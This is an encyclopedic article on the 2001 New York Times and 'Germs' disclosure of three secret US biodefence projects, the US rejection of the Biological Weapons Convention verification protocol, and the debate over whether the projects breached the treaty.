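# The 2001 disclosure of three secret US biological-threat projects by the New York Times and the book "Germs"

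## The germ-weapons treaty and the US rejection of inspections in July 2001

On 4 September 2001 three *New York Times* reporters, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad, disclosed that US agencies had secretly tested a partial model of a Soviet germ bomblet, assembled a small mock germ plant in Nevada and planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax. They gave a fuller account in their book, *Germs: Biological Weapons and America's Secret War*. The US government said the projects were protective work allowed under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty against germ weapons. Some legal scholars disagreed. The dispute was more heated because, less than six weeks earlier, the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have required states to declare biodefence sites and let international inspectors visit them.

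### The treaty and its two gaps

The United States played a large part in bringing about the BWC. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and backed a British proposal for an international ban. In *Bioterror* (2001), a review of *Germs*, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson explains that American officials saw that their own programme was pioneering a technology many other states could copy with relative ease, so it created new threats without any compensating benefit. The treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975. By the summer of 2001 it had 143 members.

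The treaty's central ban, Article I, has two parts. The first bars members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs or toxins if the kind or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It does not list forbidden germs and is usually read as a purpose test. A laboratory may hold a deadly strain to test a vaccine, but not in an amount larger than any vaccine test could need. The second part bans "weapons, equipment or means of delivery" designed to use such agents "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". This part omits the phrase about protective purposes, and much of the later legal argument depended on that omission.

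The treaty does not define defensive research. Jonathan Tucker, in *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), describes a trade-off in banning activities according to their purpose. Such a ban does not go out of date as biology advances, but it leaves open which lethal agents, and how much of them, a state may keep for threat assessment, the work of studying or imitating what an attacker could do in order to plan defences. Each government has had to decide that for itself. In the United States, a 1969 memorandum by Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, permitted research into the offensive side of germ agents where defence required it, without naming the kinds of research. A White House memorandum of December 1975 listed vulnerability studies and the testing of protective and detection equipment among the permitted activities.

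In 2001 the BWC also had no inspectors, standing organisation, binding declarations or provision for investigations. A member that suspected another of cheating could consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where five states, including Russia and the United States, hold a veto. Meselson contrasts this with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which requires members to declare past and current activities and has some two hundred inspectors.

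The Soviet Union expanded its germ-weapons programme after the treaty made it illegal. A Russian general later conceded in a newspaper interview that work at a test site in the 1970s and 1980s had violated the ban. In talks with the United States and Britain during the 1990s, Russia accepted the principle of reciprocal visits to military biological sites. But the talks failed, and in 2001 three Russian military sites still admitted no foreigners.

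### Reports that nobody has to file

Members did agree to exchange information through annual reports called confidence-building measures (CBMs), which they adopted at review conferences in 1986 and 1991. Each state is to list its highest-security laboratories, describe its national biodefence programme, including the sites and contractors that take part, and report unusual outbreaks of disease. The 1991 conference added relevant laws, past offensive and defensive programmes, and vaccine plants, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2023), the UN office that serves the treaty.

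These reports are based on the conferences' closing declarations, not on the treaty text. *Compliance and Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, divides compliance into legally binding, politically binding and wholly voluntary layers, plus a fourth, verification, which it describes as elusive. The reports belong to the political layer. A government that files nothing, or leaves something out, breaks a political commitment to the other members, but no article of the treaty requires the reports and no inspector checks them. Many governments do not file. NTI, an American non-profit that tracks arms-control treaties, counted reports from 48 states for 2016, when the treaty had about 175 members.

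### The protocol

The 1991 conference also set up a group of government experts to examine whether verification was technically possible. Their report was positive, and in 1994 a special conference assigned a new body, the Ad Hoc Group, to draft measures to strengthen the treaty, "including possible verification measures". These measures were to be included in a legally binding instrument, the protocol.

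Negotiations began in 1995 and produced a 343-page draft, with square brackets around the many passages on which delegations could not agree. On 30 March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, released his own package of compromises. Jenni Rissanen (2001) reported in *Chair Releases His "Composite Text" for Verification Protocol* that this "composite text" ran to 210 pages. Many delegations had objected to defining terms such as "biological weapon", arguing that a definition could amend the treaty, so Tóth reused the words of Article I, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group. Members would therefore have had no agreed definition of defensive research even with the protocol in force.

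Washington objected most to what states would have to declare about biodefence. Barbara Rosenberg, who chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, told Congress in June 2001 that American objections had centred on these declarations and had forced "continual weakening of the text" (*US Policy and the BWC Protocol*, 2001). Under Tóth's compromise, a government would have declared only those biodefence sites that carried out certain activities and exceeded a certain size, so it could lawfully have left smaller sites and work outside the listed activities out of its biodefence declarations. Graham Pearson, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment and a firm supporter of the protocol, wrote in *The US Rejection of the Protocol at the Eleventh Hour* (2001) that the declarations did not call for any national-security information.

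A new Organization for the Prohibition of Biological Weapons would have run the inspections, which came in several kinds:

- Transparency visits, to declared sites that the organisation picked at random.
- Clarification visits, where consultations had failed to resolve a doubt about a declaration. These could be voluntary, but a member could ask the organisation's Executive Council to make one compulsory.
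- Challenge investigations, at any site, declared or not, or in the field after a suspicious outbreak. To investigate a suspect facility, a member would have needed the votes of half the Council members present and voting.

Visits, as opposed to investigations, would have been fairly unintrusive. The host would have had at least two weeks' notice and the final say over what the inspectors did on site, and the inspectors could not have taken samples. Pearson estimated that there would be no more than seven visits a year to American drug and biotechnology plants.

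### The rejection of 25 July

The chairman's text was well received at first. Rissanen wrote in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining* that the spring session ended on 11 May with applause and "some sense of accomplishment". Press reports since April had suggested that Washington would not support the text. But on 10 July the chief US negotiator, Ambassador Donald Mahley, told a House subcommittee that the administration was still "grappling with its final decision", according to the State Department's Office of International Information Programs. The next session opened in Geneva on 23 July, and in the first two days more than 50 of the 55 or so participating states called for completing the protocol on the basis of Tóth's text.

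On the third day of the session, Donald Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, told the group that the United States could not support the text, "even with changes". The State Department's copy of the speech is dated 25 July 2001. Tucker's 2004 article puts the rejection in August, when the session broke up. That must be a slip, since an earlier article, Tucker's (2002) *Preventing Terrorist Access to Dangerous Pathogens*, placed it four months before November 2001.

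Mahley argued mainly that the inspections would catch almost nobody. Chemical weapons depend on a limited number of recognisable plants, which inspectors can list and visit regularly. No such list is possible for biology, because almost any sizeable biological facility could turn to weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, if not tens of thousands. Declarations would therefore cover a nearly random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random sample of those, mostly in countries with little reason to cheat. He called this "twice-removed randomness" and saw no deterrent in it. Tougher rules would not help either, he argued, because his government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not yield useful, accurate or complete information. He still held this view in 2010,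 when he described the chemical treaty as an "albatross" around the neck of the talks (Dando and Whitby, 2025).

Mahley next argued that the United States had the most to lose on biodefence, because its programme was the most extensive that any participant had described. He said that narrow rules on what to declare would let a cheat hide serious work in facilities it had no duty to declare, while rules broad enough to capture all biodefence work would make the risk to sensitive information "truly unbearable". He mentioned no classified project, and whether such projects had influenced the decision did not become a public question until September.

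The last major objection was that inspections could expose company secrets. A plant's capacity can reveal the size of a firm's market, and the layout of its production line can reveal how it keeps costs down. Inspectors might infer such things even if the host used every safeguard in the text, and using them all might make the host look as though it had something to hide. Mahley added that some delegations wanted to use the protocol to dismantle existing export controls, and that parts of the text would not get through the US Senate.

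At a press conference the same day, Mahley told reporters that the United States had never regarded the draft as a verification protocol, because it did not believe that anyone could verify the BWC in the American sense of the word (Mahley, 2001, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*). He said that challenge investigations had not been among his major difficulties and might have some value if aimed at particularly suspicious places, but he doubted that they could work under this draft.

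Supporters of the protocol largely accepted that it could not reliably detect cheating. Rosenberg had told Congress that no regime could detect violations with high confidence and that the negotiators had never tried to design one that could. They aimed to make cheating riskier. After the rejection, Meselson similarly argued that the administration seemed not to have appreciated that the protocol's value lay less in raising American confidence than in making a government tempted to cheat less sure that it could hide its work and escape sanctions.

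Rosenberg supported this claim with an argument from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA. A cheat would prefer to hide a weapons programme inside a legitimate facility, where the equipment and staff have an innocent explanation, but random visits would make that unsafe. Moving the work to an undeclared site would remove that cover, and the cheat would have to hide everything that should have been declared. The site's mere existence would be a violation, and any evidence of it could lead to a challenge investigation.

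This answer is stronger than it may look, because it does not depend on the random visits finding anything. It does depend on somebody, most likely an intelligence service, noticing the undeclared site, and then on half the votes in the Council. Mahley had considered deterrence and dismissed it, but his calculation about samples within samples covers only the visits and largely fails to address visits combined with investigations. Rosenberg also pointed out that the Americans had themselves asked for many of the weaknesses they complained of, including the two weeks' notice, the host's control over visits and the partial coverage of biodefence sites. The point is fair, but it does not refute Mahley's claim that a stronger text would have failed too. The unsigned editorial in the journal that carried Pearson's article proposed trial inspections at biodefence and industrial sites, so that governments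 could judge from shared experience.

The protocol's supporters had the stronger case on secrecy, at least for companies. Pearson noted that the draft protected commercial information more strongly than the chemical treaty, to which the United States already belonged and under which many of the same firms could face inspection. Some of the official US case was wrong. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, warned on 28 July of "Libyan and Iraqi inspectors" in American pharmaceutical companies, but the draft did not provide for national inspectors and let a state refuse inspectors of a given nationality. On biodefence, Pearson observed that no other participant with a biodefence programme shared the American fear. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the United States had the largest programme and perhaps the most to conceal. Meselson asked how, without a protocol, the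 United States would persuade other countries that it was not developing biological weapons itself.

The Bush administration and its critics also disagreed about whether the Clinton administration would have rejected the protocol. Secretary of State Colin Powell suggested on 29 July that it would probably have reached the same conclusion. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological-weapons policy in the Clinton White House, replied in a newspaper article on 24 August that the Clinton administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Mahley, who had served under both presidents, maintained that he had made the same objections all along.

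In Geneva most delegations saw no point in negotiating further without the United States. They spent the rest of the session trying to agree on a procedural report, but failed in the early hours of 18 August because they could not settle whether to mention, even indirectly, the American role in the collapse of the talks. Nobody cancelled the 1994 mandate, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) still treats it as standing. But the Ad Hoc Group had no further meetings scheduled. The treaty's members were next due to meet at a review conference in Geneva on 19 November 2001, to which the United States intended to bring its own proposals.

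## How the reporters uncovered the projects and what they published

When the Geneva session ended on 18 August 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad had been working on their book for about three years. That figure comes from RFE/RL (2001), a US-funded broadcaster that covered a talk they gave in New York that October. Smithsonian Magazine's *Review of GERMS* says they began in 1997, when they set out to learn why the government was preparing to vaccinate its troops against anthrax. Bangor Daily News' *Bioterrorism film to air next month on 'Nova'*, about a documentary that followed the reporters, says only that they began more than two years before October 2001. By all three accounts, they started before the CIA finished its work on the bomblet and before the Nevada plant first ran.

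### Named and unnamed sources

The publisher's description in BookBrowse's *Summary and Reviews of Germs by Judith Miller, et. al* mentions hundreds of interviews, newly declassified documents and visits to former Soviet germ laboratories. President Bill Clinton told Miller and Broad in a January 1999 interview that the thought of a germ attack "keeps me awake at night", according to The American Prospect (2001). He is unlikely to have been their source for the three projects, since officials later told the reporters that nobody had briefed him on them.

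Most of the people who described the projects did so anonymously. *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, the front-page article of 4 September (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), relies on unnamed intelligence, Pentagon and White House officials from the Clinton and Bush administrations. It quotes only three people by name. Bill Harlow spoke for the CIA. James Brooks, a spokesman for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), defended the security of the anthrax project's contractor but declined to discuss the project further. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the BWC, was responding to the research as the reporters described it to him.

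In FRONTLINE's *Judith Miller*, an interview recorded in July 2006, Miller described how she dealt with such sources in her work generally. She said that national-security officials had to take polygraph tests, which asked early on about unauthorised conversations with journalists. Many would not speak from an office telephone, so she called before eight in the morning or after eight at night. She also thought that almost all leaks had a political motive. She named one source for *Germs*, Lewis Libby, later known as Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff. The book quotes Libby, who had been "very helpful" to her co-authors, but she did not connect him with the three projects.

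Much of the detail about the CIA's work came from anonymous intelligence officials, who insisted that it was lawful. They were not ideal sources because they had a programme to defend. But the article also includes the objections of White House aides and a State Department official, so the reporters had heard the other side, though perhaps at second hand. The government confirmed the outline almost at once. Harlow acknowledged "laboratory or experimental" work in the article. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), held the same day, the Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke identified the bomblet project as the CIA's and answered questions about the other two.

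The disclosure was partly a leak, but the Nevada plant's sponsor helped make that project public. A reporter at the briefing said that, according to the *Times*, the newspaper and ABC News had toured the plant, and Clarke did not dispute this. The front-page article does not mention a tour, so the reporter was presumably referring to a companion piece on the plant. *Nevada Test Site*, a page on the military affairs website GlobalSecurity.org, uses footage from an ABC report to identify the building. The documentary crew also went to Nevada with the reporters. *Secret Nevada lab used off-the-shelf products to create anthrax* (Lowy, 2001) says that the agency responsible "went public" with the project on 4 September.

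### Clear Vision

The CIA began its project, code-named Clear Vision, in 1997 to study the weapons an enemy might use to deliver germs. Until then, American intelligence agencies had concentrated on the germs themselves. The CIA had reports that at least one country was trying to buy Soviet-designed bomblets, and it wanted to know how much damage they could do. Its spies tried to find or buy one, and when they failed, the agency approved building a replica.

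The CIA ran two sets of tests at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a military contractor, using simulants, harmless substances that stand in for dangerous agents. Intelligence officials stressed to Miller and colleagues that the model was only part of a bomb and could not have worked as a weapon.

The agency's lawyers approved the project because its intent was defensive. White House staff learned of it only after it had started, and some doubted that the benefits justified the risks. A White House lawyer then led a review by several departments, and the review also found no violation of the treaty. Officials debated the question again after the tests ended in 2000, and this time they disagreed. The CIA closed Clear Vision in the last year of the Clinton administration, though the article does not say that the legal dispute was the reason.

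### Bacchus

The front-page article describes the Nevada plant without naming the project, and attributes it only to "Pentagon experts". The next day, *Secret US germ tests threat to treaty* (Watson, 2001), in *The Times* of London, identified the sponsor as the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the part of the Pentagon that deals with the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The book calls the project Bacchus, evidently from an acronym usually spelled BACUS, for Biotechnology Activity Characterization by Unconventional Signatures. A "signature" here is any outward sign that could reveal what people are doing inside a building.

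AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory*, an account of a press visit in October 2001, dates the two test runs to November 1999 and August 2000. The *Nevada Test Site* page gives 1997 as the year DTRA started the programme, which cannot be quite right because the Defense Department created the agency in 1998. A predecessor may have begun the planning, or someone may have used Clear Vision's date by mistake.

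Officials gave two accounts of the plant's purpose. Pentagon officials told the *Times* that it showed how easily a terrorist or hostile state could build one from commercial materials. Clarke said the agency was studying signatures, and when asked whether that meant detection, she replied, "I believe so." Linda Ritchie, an army spokeswoman, later told AlterNet that the aim was to learn how hard and costly such a plant would be to build, and then to see whether anyone outside could detect it. The accounts are compatible, since a test of detection needs a realistic target, but the project's official name suggests that detection was the main aim.

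Edward Hammond, who reviewed the book in The Texas Observer's *Building the Bio-Bombs*, wrote that it describes a second team that tried to detect and monitor the first. Hammond ran the Austin office of the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons. He remarked that an adversary could see the exercise as practice in hiding a germ plant, which is fair, because the knowledge gained would help with either detecting a plant or hiding one.

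The project had ended by September 2001, and Clarke said that the plant had produced only simulants. Jay Davis, the former DTRA head who oversaw the work, told Lowy that the agency had left out the final steps towards a weapon to avoid violating the treaty. The front-page article mentions no separate legal review of the plant and reports that the Pentagon had not told the White House about the plant. Clarke maintained that all the work had gone through the appropriate legal reviews. Ritchie would not discuss the results, most of which were still classified.

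### Jefferson and the anthrax strain

The third project was only a plan. Russian scientists had described a modified strain of anthrax at a conference in Britain in 1995 and published their work in a scientific journal in late 1997. Their paper raised doubts about whether existing vaccines would protect against the strain, just after the Pentagon had decided to vaccinate American soldiers. US officials asked Russia for a sample. Russia repeatedly promised one, but it had not arrived by September 2001. In an update to its briefing transcript, the US Department of Defense said that the Russian laboratory had applied for an export licence that August and was awaiting a decision.

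The CIA drew up its own plans to recreate the strain. Intelligence officials said it hesitated because it had no specific report that an adversary was trying to turn the strain into a weapon. In 2001 the DIA took over the idea and placed it under Jefferson, a programme meant to prevent surprise in biological and chemical warfare. Battelle was to make the strain, and the stated purpose was to test whether the vaccine given to American troops would work against it.

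Pentagon lawyers had reviewed the proposal and found that it complied with the treaty. Miller and colleagues reported that the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, was expected to give final approval later in September. Clarke was more cautious, saying that nobody in the United States had made the strain and that no work on it was under way. The DIA's director wanted more legal review, consultation between agencies and briefings to Congress. Clarke said the Pentagon planned to proceed after that.

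### What was new, and what the book added

Clarke said that Jefferson had been running since 1997 and that its existence was not classified, though details of the work might be. The Russian experiment had been in the open literature for nearly four years, but the *Times* disclosed the American plan to copy it. The article also presented Clear Vision and the Nevada plant as previously undisclosed, and nobody at the Pentagon briefing contradicted that. Clarke did not know whether the existence of those two projects had been classified.

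The Times also reported that officials had argued among themselves about whether the bomblet tests were legal. Some officials told the reporters that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol in July. Clarke denied this the day the article appeared.

The book covers much more than the three secret projects. It opens with a religious cult in Oregon that gave hundreds of people food poisoning in 1984, and goes on to the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes, American plans in the 1960s to attack Cuba with germs, and the biodefence effort that Clinton launched. It supplied the name of the plant project and the story of the team that tried to detect the plant. For the other two projects, the newspaper article had already given most of the information about sponsors, purposes and legal reviews that was needed for the later argument.

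### Was the article timed to the book?

Watson wrote on 5 September that the *Times* had timed its report to coincide with the book's "imminent publication". The best-supported publication date for *Germs*, by Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), is 2 October 2001, four weeks after the article. Miller's own website and the catalogue of Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE 2001), a journalists' association, both give that date. BookBrowse gives 1 September, which looks like a placeholder for the month. The *Bangor Daily News* wrote in October that the book had come out "last month", so some copies may have reached shops early.

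The book was indeed imminent, but Watson cites no source for the claim that the *Times* chose its date for that reason. A similar but more ordinary explanation is that the newspaper wanted to publish before any reviewer of the book could report the projects. The Texas Observer says that review copies went out at about the time of the article, so the *Times* would have had good reason to print its own reporters' discovery without delay.

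Hammond made a more serious charge. He argued that the reporters had "almost certainly" known about Clear Vision and Bacchus before July, while the protocol was still under negotiation, and asked whether the *Times* had held the story back to promote the book. He thought Washington might have accepted the protocol to prove that its intentions were defensive if the story had come out earlier.

The first part is plausible, because both projects had ended by the end of 2000 and publishers normally need months to turn a manuscript into review copies. But the reporters could have known about the projects before they had a story ready to print. The DIA took over the anthrax plan only in 2001, and the published article discusses the July rejection, so the reporters were still working on it after the talks had failed. Hammond himself wrote that "we'll never know" whether the newspaper had waited.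 His claim about the protocol is harder to believe, because the administration firmly objected to declaring any biodefence work.

The *Nevada Test Site* page suggests instead that the disclosure was timed to congressional hearings on DTRA's budget. Its only evidence is the timing itself. Budget politics might explain why an agency would open a secret plant to journalists, but not why the CIA's project appeared in the same article.

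The article does not say when the reporters learned of each project, or whether officials asked them to leave anything out. The government knew a story was coming. Harlow and Brooks had given comments for it, and Clarke told the briefing that she had been looking into the matter "for the last couple of days". She also said she did not think the published details had harmed the programme. That could be because officials had little to ask the reporters to withhold, or because the reporters had already withheld it.

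### A bestseller after the anthrax letters

The attacks of 11 September came one week after the article. In early October, doctors in Florida diagnosed a case of anthrax, the first sign that somebody was sending the bacterium through the US mail. By the end of the month, the outbreak had killed four people and infected 15, according to RFE/RL.

On 12 October Miller opened an envelope at her desk in the *Times* newsroom and white powder spilled over her face, sweater and hands. CNN's *America Strikes Back* (2001) reported the letter that evening, when the country had four confirmed anthrax cases. The powder tested negative, and the letter was a hoax. Miller described the episode in the *Times* two days later, writing that she was no longer covering a story but had become the story herself.

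*Germs* reached number one on the newspaper's nonfiction bestseller list dated 28 October and stayed there for a second week. Readers were now buying it as a guide to terrorism. When the authors spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, on 29 October, they discussed who might have sent the letters and how poorly American hospitals could detect an attack. In September the Nevada plant had raised a question about treaty compliance, but by the end of October Lowy was calling the project "eerily prescient".

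Reviewers mostly admired the book. Meselson, writing in *The New York Review of Books*, called it "a clear and informative account". Gideon Rose, in the *New York Times Book Review*, found the book somewhat alarmist in tone but praised its carefully assembled case, according to extracts on BookBrowse. Hammond was the harshest, though he still recommended the book for its chronicle of Clear Vision and Bacchus. He complained that it never mentioned the United States was supposed to report such work in its annual CBMs, and that it would lead readers to trust biodefence spending over inspections.

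The documentary, *Bioterror*, was made for the public-television series NOVA. Its producers had planned an hour-long film for February 2002. After the anthrax letters, they extended it to 90 minutes and worked day and night to finish it early. It aired on 13 November, six days before members of the Biological Weapons Convention were due to meet in Geneva.

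## Whether the projects broke the treaty

The government answered the charge of non-compliance by saying that the work was defensive. "We are honouring the treaty," the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, told reporters on the day the article appeared, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001). An unnamed official told Miller and colleagues that the treaty permitted research on both germs and germ munitions, so long as it was for "protective or defensive purposes". Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* quotes Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who called the official reading a "gross misrepresentation" that "risks doing serious violence" to the treaty.

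The unnamed official treated the two parts of Article I as one, but only the first part, which covers germs and toxins, makes an exception for protective purposes. Defensive intent is therefore a stronger legal defense for some of the projects than for others.

### What US policy allowed

American presidents had long ago told their agencies roughly where defensive work stopped. President Nixon's directive of November 1969, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, went to the director of the CIA as well as to the Pentagon, and allowed research into offensive aspects of germs where defence required it. Milton Leitenberg's *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* quotes the staff study behind the decision. According to the study, even a purely defensive programme would need some offensive research and development,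 but work on mass production and weaponisation counted as offensive.

The directive is older than the treaty, so it cannot show what the treaty permits. The 1975 guidance is better evidence, because officials wrote it to implement the treaty. In *United States Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention*, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll told the White House that agencies needed more precise guidelines on protective and peaceful purposes, which the treaty did not spell out. He enclosed an agreed list of permitted activities but left the types and quantities of germs to case-by-case judgement.

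Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, sent the guidance to the agencies on 23 December 1975. Tucker points out that it authorised "vulnerability studies" but not the creation of new pathogens or weaponisation techniques for threat assessment, and concludes that the secret studies of the late 1990s "clearly exceeded" its limits. *Preventing the Hostile Use of Biotechnology*, an editorial of September 2002 in the *CBW Conventions Bulletin*, likewise described parts of the US programme as "well beyond" those limits. That seems too strong for the anthrax plan, because the list gives examples and is not presented as complete, and an official could fairly describe a test of the army's vaccine as a vulnerability study.

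The critics have a stronger case on the bomblet. In a memorandum to President Ford with the same title as Ingersoll's, Scowcroft explained what each agency would have to certify. An agency could keep germs and toxins if it held them only for permitted purposes, but it had to certify that it had destroyed its weapons and delivery equipment or diverted them to peaceful purposes. The scheme had no category for weapons kept for study. The word "diverted" fits old equipment put to a new use much better than a new device built to a weapon's design, though a lawyer might argue that it covers a bomb under defensive test.

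The Pentagon still read the treaty strictly in 1989. *Defending Against Biodefence* (Rosenberg, 2003) quotes its environmental statement on the biodefence programme, which ruled out "any weapons, even defensive ones". That May, Colonel David Huxsoll, who commanded the army's main biodefence laboratory, told a Senate committee that the treaty clearly prohibited work on the stability, dissemination and delivery of a germ weapon. He was describing how a country would create a weapon, so his testimony does not quite cover a replica built for study. The environmental statement does seem to cover one, but it governed a Pentagon programme and not the CIA.

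### Clear Vision and the ban on weapons

Questions about the bomblet project's legality came up three times between mid-1999 and early 2001, by Rosenberg's count. The CIA's lawyers had cleared the project at the start, and the review led by a White House lawyer had agreed with them, but officials disagreed after the tests. A State Department official argued that the second part of Article I barred a country from building even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever its reasons. "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb," another official said at the time. The CIA still considered the project legal, and intelligence officials told Miller and colleagues that the agency was ready to reopen the dispute.

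Nobody settled whether the projects broke the treaty. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) says that the CIA's project became more controversial as the agency briefed White House officials and the congressional intelligence committees, and that the agency did not ask for more money. Once the project was over, no one needed a ruling. It is also unclear whose ruling would have counted. According to Scowcroft's memorandum, the State Department's Legal Office was responsible for interpreting US treaty obligations. If that was still so in 2000, the CIA's lawyers could not properly have made the final decision. But the State Department official in the story is not identified by name or title, and may not have spoken for the Legal Office.

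Christian Enemark, an Australian security scholar, later made the strict case in detail in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*. He based it on the word "designed" in the second part of Article I, which he takes to refer to how an object is engineered, not to what its owner plans to do with it. A rifle is still designed to fire bullets even if someone uses it to stir paint. On this reading, a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet is designed for hostile use, whatever the CIA meant to do with it.

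A practical reason for such a rule is that few devices for spreading germs as weapons have peaceful uses. Many germs do, so a total ban on holding them would stop medical research. Tucker reports the critics' view that the drafters made this part of the treaty unconditional so that no violator could collect all the components of a weapon and call them defensive. In November 2002 a group of non-governmental organisations gave another reason in a draft code of conduct, which Rosenberg reprints. They argued that a state under pressure in war might use germ weapons it had made for another purpose.

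The CIA's best reply probably rests on the phrase "for hostile purposes" in the second part. The agency could say that its contractor designed the replica to take measurements. The strict reading also has awkward results, and Enemark accepts that it would stop a government museum from displaying an old germ bomb. Still, the strict reading fits the text better. The CIA's reply requires reading "designed" as "intended" and giving weapons an exception that the drafters wrote only for germs.

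American criminal law may explain why the CIA's lawyers were so confident. A 1990 statute makes it a crime to develop or possess a germ weapon, but it exempts germs, toxins and delivery systems held for protective or other peaceful purposes. Enemark suggests that the exemption for delivery systems, which Article I lacks, may have led officials to think Clear Vision was legitimate. Although the statute could protect a contractor from prosecution in the United States, it could not widen the exception in a treaty with more than 140 other members.

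Officials also stressed that the model lacked a fuse and other parts. This matters to whether it was a "weapon", since nobody could have used it as one. It matters less to Article I's ban on "equipment or means of delivery", because a ban on developing such things would mean little if it applied only to finished ones. Rosenberg adds that the CIA could not have tested how the device performed unless it worked in some fashion. The missing parts are better evidence that the government did not intend to build an arsenal, which would eventually require complete bombs. But if intent alone made the project lawful, the CIA did not need the argument about the fuse. Rosenberg thought the agency was "covering all eventualities", but lawyers usually do that, whether or not their case is sound.

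Statements by James Leonard, a former negotiator of the treaty, support both sides. He told Miller and colleagues that research on microbes or munitions could be justified, depending on the specifics, and that the secret work as they described it was "foolish, but not illegal". Enemark cites a stricter account from him, in which the negotiators never meant to legitimise delivery devices built for defence, because any country could then have made all the components of a weapon in the name of defence. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The stricter one deserves more weight because it gives a reason drawn from the negotiations, while the other is a reaction to a reporter's summary. Leonard was not much interested in the legal question in September 2001, when Brugger quotes him as saying that "marginal violations" of a treaty seldom become big issues unless somebody takes them up for other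 reasons.

Clear Vision probably breached Article I, though the CIA has a weak but not absurd counterargument based on the phrase about hostile purposes.

### Bacchus: harmless germs and ordinary equipment

The Nevada plant made only simulants, which is nearly a complete defence under the first part of Article I. Making small amounts of a harmless germ to study detection easily passes the purpose test. Zanders and colleagues report that legal reviews cleared the plant because its purpose was defensive and nobody intended to make a real weapons agent there. They attribute the reviews to the CIA, which is odd because the project belonged to DTRA, a Pentagon agency.

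Enemark finds a possible breach in the second part. He argues that the United States had put together everything needed to produce a biological weapon except the dangerous germ, and that one could call the result equipment designed for hostile use. He judges the plant's legality "at best questionable".

This reading is harder to accept than his reading of the bomblet. The second part bans equipment designed to *use* germs for hostile purposes, and a plant of this kind produces germs. The parts were also commercial products designed for ordinary industry, which helps the government's case. One can reply that it matters more that DTRA combined them to imitate a weapons plant. But that is an objection to the purpose of the whole exercise, which was to learn whether anyone could spot such a plant.

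A plant could break the treaty even if it held no dangerous germs. Meselson describes a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, that never stockpiled weapons but was meant to begin production as soon as Moscow gave the order. Its staff rehearsed with real anthrax. If DTRA had kept the Nevada plant ready for a similar order, the use of simulants would have been a weak defense. No source suggests that it did, and the project had ended before the newspapers reported it. Of the three projects, Bacchus looks the easiest to defend on the treaty's text.

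### Jefferson and the purpose test

The anthrax plan involved a germ but no weapon, so the purpose test applies directly. At the Pentagon briefing on 4 September, Victoria Clarke said the treaty allowed "small, limited quantities" of a known agent for protective study. She presented the phrase as though it came from the treaty, but it does not appear in Article I.

The difference matters in three ways. First, the treaty sets no size limit. The lawfulness of an amount depends on whether a protective or other peaceful purpose justifies it, so a fairly large amount may be lawful and a tiny one unlawful. Second, the treaty does not distinguish known germs from new ones. The word "known" also made the plan sound more routine than it was, since American scientists had never examined the strain and Clarke said only that the Russians "may have been developing" it. Third, her summary left out the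 second part of Article I. According to the Defense Department transcript, she told reporters that the treaty permits work that is "purely defensive in nature", which is true of work on germs but not clearly true of work on bombs.

The plan still does fairly well under the real test. The Russian strain had reportedly defeated Russia's own vaccine in animals, and the Pentagon wanted to know whether the American vaccine, which was different, would work against it. Enemark concedes that a strain able to evade a vaccine might seem to have no peaceful use in any quantity, but he thinks it "probably a fairer reading" that copying a known threat to find countermeasures is protective. He still has some doubt because a military body would be making a dangerous germ resist the most likely defence against it. He writes as if the Americans had already made the strain, although Clarke had denied this.

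Elisa Harris, the former Clinton adviser, also thought the plan lawful. In *Research Not to be Hidden*, she considered it alongside the Russian experiment and an Australian study that had accidentally shown how someone might make a highly lethal agent. She wrote that none of the three broke the treaty, but that each raised "legitimate concerns". As her title suggests, she objected to secrecy. She credited the Russians with publishing their work, but asked why they had not shared a sample if their intentions were peaceful.

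Alexander Gorbovsky, a senior official in Russia's Munitions Agency, took the opposite view. He said on 5 September that the treaty did not prohibit vaccine development but that "developing a new strain of anthrax would be a violation of the ban". Article I contains no such rule. If it did, the Russian scientists at Obolensk who first made the strain would have broken it. Gorbovsky would have needed to argue that the American purpose was not protective, but Disarmament Diplomacy's report of his remarks includes no such argument.

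Even the organisations behind the 2002 code of conduct treated new germs and delivery devices differently. They said that the treaty prohibits delivery devices built for defence, but they called new germs made for threat assessment incompatible with its "spirit and intent". They defined new germs as ones that had not existed before, so a copy of the Russian strain would arguably have fallen outside the definition.

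### The projects missing from the annual reports

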